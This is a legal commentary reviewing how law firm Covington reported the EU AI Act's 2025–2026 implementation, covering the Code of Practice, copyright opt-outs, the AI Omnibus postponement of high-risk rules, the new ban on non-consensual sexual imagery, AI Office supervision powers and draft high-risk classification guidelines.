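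The AI Office also relies on reports from others, and has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a European Commission complaints channel for downstream providers. A company that builds on a GPAI model can use the channel if, for example, the developer refuses to supply documentation. The company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

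### Machine-readable copyright opt-outs

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For material online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Signatories of the Code promise to obey it, along with later versions of the standard and other "appropriate" protocols. The Code does not settle which other protocols are appropriate.

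On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on that question, which Covington's lawyers summarised on Inside Privacy. The Commission asked rightsholders, model providers and others which technical solutions were feasible and likely to be widely used. It wanted protocols that would work the same way across media, languages and sectors. Responses were due by 9 January 2026, and signatories of the Code would be automatically invited to the workshops. The Commission planned to publish a list of generally agreed solutions afterwards and review it at least every two years.

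The post is neutral between providers and rightsholders, perhaps because the firm works for both. Fredericka Argent, who co-wrote it, advises technology companies on copyright and represents rightsholders in publishing and software. Providers' crawlers may have to recognise more than robots.txt. A wider choice of protocols matters to rightsholders because robots.txt only protects a website. A photographer can use it to block crawlers from her own site but not from another site that has copied her pictures. An opt-out embedded in the image file could travel with the copy, but it would work only if nobody removed it and crawlers looked for it.

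## Postponing and amending the Act (July 2025 to December 2026)

In the summer of 2025 industry groups asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, and the Commission refused. The law firm King & Spalding, in *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025), read the refusal as a strong signal that neither technical problems nor the EU's drive to simplify its laws would pause the Act. That was right for model providers, whose duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned. But four months after the refusal, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems. Covington's June report that the Commission was hinting at a delay proved more accurate on those rules.

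### The case for delay and the case against

The main reason was a lack of standards. A harmonised standard turns a broad requirement, such as human oversight, into steps that a provider can follow and check, and a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the rest.

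*EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), Covington's post on the final deal, gives this reason and adds that some duties are hard to put into practice, especially those involving testing, documentation and outside assessment. The recitals of the European Union's final regulation give another reason, which the post omits: the member states were late in appointing their authorities and setting up the system for checking products.

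The objection to the delay is that it weakens protection. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program in early 2027 cannot benefit from duties that start in December 2027. The delay also lets more systems stay outside the rules permanently. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start, and the AI Omnibus moves this cut-off along with the start date. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design stays the same, unless it is meant for public authorities. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Once a provider has sold one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling others of the same type and model under the exemption.

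According to the regulation, its changes do not reduce the level of protection. This claim is hard to accept for these systems, though many software products change so often that they may not keep the exemption for long. It is also unclear how much the duties would have achieved in August 2026, when providers had no standards to work to and some countries had no authority to enforce them. Covington mentions the new cut-off in its November post on Inside Privacy but not in its May post on the deal. A client deciding when to launch a product would want to know about the cut-off.

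### From the proposal to the final law

Under the November proposal, the high-risk rules would apply once the Commission had decided that standards or other support tools were available, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. In the deal of 7 May 2026, the Parliament and the Council kept the two latest dates and dropped the condition. This only removed the possibility of an earlier start, which the slow work on standards had made unlikely. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* warns that the dates now apply whether or not the standards are ready, but Covington's November post makes clear that this was also true of the latest dates in the proposal.

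The table shows what this means for five cases.

| Case | Original date | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | 2 August 2026 | When support is ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | When support is ready, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Image generator on sale before August 2026: marking its output as artificial | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
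| Chatbot: telling people that it is AI | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| New GPAI model | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |

EU lawmakers separated the AI Omnibus from a wider package of changes to digital law so that it could take effect before the AI Act's high-risk rules started to apply on 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. Covington had correctly predicted approval in June and publication in July.

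The last two rows are easy to miss in news of a "delay". The title of Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) refers to the transparency obligations. An image generator that went on sale on 3 August 2026 had to mark its output immediately, because the extra four months were only for older systems.

In May 2026, less than three months before the transparency duties began, Covington published a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on them. Under the draft, a provider does not have to disclose that a system is AI if this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers may meet that test, but a chatbot on a company's help page may not. The guidelines also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence. If the provider cannot reliably tell whether an agent will deal with a person, it should instruct the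 agent to identify itself as AI wherever it is likely to do so. For instance, an agent that phones restaurants to book tables would have to tell whoever answers that it is AI.

According to the guidelines, no single marking technique is good enough yet, so providers have to combine several. Covington's lawyers infer that small providers will not be able to argue that marking is technically infeasible just because it is expensive.

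### Did the core obligations change?

Under the heading "No Change of Core Structural Obligations", the May post on Inside Privacy gives AI literacy and the registration of systems as examples, but describes how each changed.

The Commission had proposed deleting the AI literacy duty and leaving governments to encourage training. The final law keeps the duty but weakens it. Companies used to have to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of" it, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. A company that does nothing still breaks the law, but White & Case concludes that companies run less risk if an employee turns out to know too little.

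A provider that treats an Annex III system as not high-risk under Article 6(3) must register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to end this requirement, but the final law only removes two items from the entry. Covington's lawyers write that this preserves "the underlying transparency objective". However, one of the removed items is a short summary of the provider's reasons for treating the system as not high-risk, so people who consult the database will still see that a provider relies on the exemption, but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

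The heading also seems inconsistent with an earlier part of the same post, which calls the new treatment of machinery "the most structurally significant change". The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can now limit individual duties where product safety law already gives equal protection. White & Case tells companies to watch how the Commission uses this power, which Covington's post does not mention.

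Still, the claim is mostly right for the firm's technology clients. The AI Omnibus does not amend the articles on risk management, logs, human oversight and accuracy for high-risk systems, or those on the duties of GPAI providers. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, has more time to comply but must do much the same work.

The May post also omits a change affecting the Code of Practice. The AI Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, on the grounds that they have only limited legal effect. Covington had expected such an approval in July 2025. Signatories can rely on the Commission's favourable assessment alone.

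### The ban on sexual images without consent

The AI Omnibus also tightens the law. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission counts this as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban was not in the November proposal. The Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament added a similar ban at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

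A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to sell a system intended for the purpose, such as a "nudification" app. The second, which matters more to developers of general image models, is to fail to take reasonable and adequate safety measures when users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from a system without significant technical changes. The recitals list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

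Covington explains both routes well, but its summary mentions only measures to prevent the material. The European Union's final text also requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. A filter that worked on the day of release is therefore not enough if users later find a way around it. A developer that has published a model's weights has fewer ways to correct misuse, and the recitals take the method of release into account.

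The post also mentions a "narrow carve-out" for child abuse material where national law provides a defence. It does not say that this can cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce prohibited output. Developers need such tests to check that their safeguards work, but each country's law determines whether they may run them.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material, so accidental output does not count. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so someone who makes these images for private purposes may fall outside the ban, though criminal law may still apply to them.

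### The AI Office's control over AI systems

The AI Office already supervised GPAI models, and the AI Omnibus also gives it exclusive control over many of the systems built on them. It supervises a company's chatbot if that company, or another in the same group, developed the underlying model, while the national authority supervises a chatbot that a start-up builds on someone else's model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. Employers and other outside customers who use any of these systems stay under national supervision.

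Systems built on a provider's own model have four exceptions:

- AI in products that EU safety law covers (Annex I)
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- certain systems provided by the police, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI used in the administration of justice

Covington lists the first three but not the fourth, though it introduces its list with "including". A developer that sells its own model to courts as a research tool for judges would want to know that a national authority will supervise it.

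The firm describes the new arrangement as a trade-off for global developers, who deal with a single EU supervisor for these systems, but one with strong powers. The AI Office can inspect business premises, copy records, order access to a system and make a company's commitments binding. If a company does not cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

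The AI Office's power to fine these companies is broader than the post's phrase "substantial fines" suggests. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those outside the Act's usual list of offences. As worded, the power covers even the softened literacy duty, so a model developer that does nothing to train its staff may face a much larger fine than its customers would.

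### Fines for not informing downstream providers

A company that buys a general text-analysis system and adapts it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider must now supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing, where the new provider needs these to meet its own duties. If the original provider does not, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

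The same fine applies if a provider of a high-risk system and its supplier fail to agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. The AI Omnibus expressly adds suppliers of AI models to this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a GPAI model.

Covington reports these changes accurately but leaves out an important exception. The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Specifying this would be the simplest way for many software companies to avoid the duty, though it does not release them from the written agreement. The post's heading says that breaches "now" carry fines, but the duties do not start until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because Article 25 belongs to the part of the Act that the AI Omnibus postponed.

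### The draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. It published a draft on 19 May. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In a June 2026 post on Inside Privacy, Covington picks out the points it thinks will matter most in practice, several of which concern companies that sell general-purpose systems or agents.

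The Commission would judge an agent made up of several components as a whole, except for any component that is genuinely separable and does not contribute to a high-risk use. In a recruitment agent, for example, one component might copy details from CVs into a table, a second score the candidates and a third write to them. The first might be exempt on its own because it does only a narrow procedural task. But if its output feeds into the scoring, the Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing an agent into harmless-looking steps.

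Marketing also helps to define a system's intended purpose. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will assume that the intended purpose includes any high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A company that advertises its assistant as able to "handle any task in your office" could therefore have put a high-risk recruitment tool on the market.

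Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or advertising promote them. This is probably the post's most useful warning for a developer of general-purpose systems. Its lawyers can quickly add an exclusion to the terms, but its sales team may be reluctant to stop showing customers how well the product screens job applications. A developer that relies on the Article 25 exception would be wise to make its marketing match its terms.

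The draft also reads the Article 6(3) exemption narrowly. A system can qualify only if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them
- prepares material for an assessment that a person leads

Even then, the system must not profile people or materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system is not exempt merely because a person approves each result. A program that tidies the formatting of applications might qualify, but one that recommends whom to interview would not, even if a manager makes the final choice. Covington does not say whether it agrees with the Commission or discuss how a court might read the exemption.

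Covington's post gave 23 June 2026 as the closing date for the consultation on the draft, but the Commission extended it by a month, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version, which does not seem to have appeared by early December.

The firm does not seem to have written about the AI Omnibus since it became law, either. On 25 November 2026 the newest entry in its list of AI Act posts on Inside Privacy was the one on the draft guidelines. The list omits the May post on the deal, so it may omit a later post too. Jadzia Pierce co-wrote both posts, and her Inside Privacy page shows that she has since covered data protection in AI agents and children's safety online, but not the AI Act. Clients who rely on the blogs therefore have the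 firm's account of a provisional deal rather than the final law. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes between the two as mainly technical, and the dates in Covington's May post match the law.
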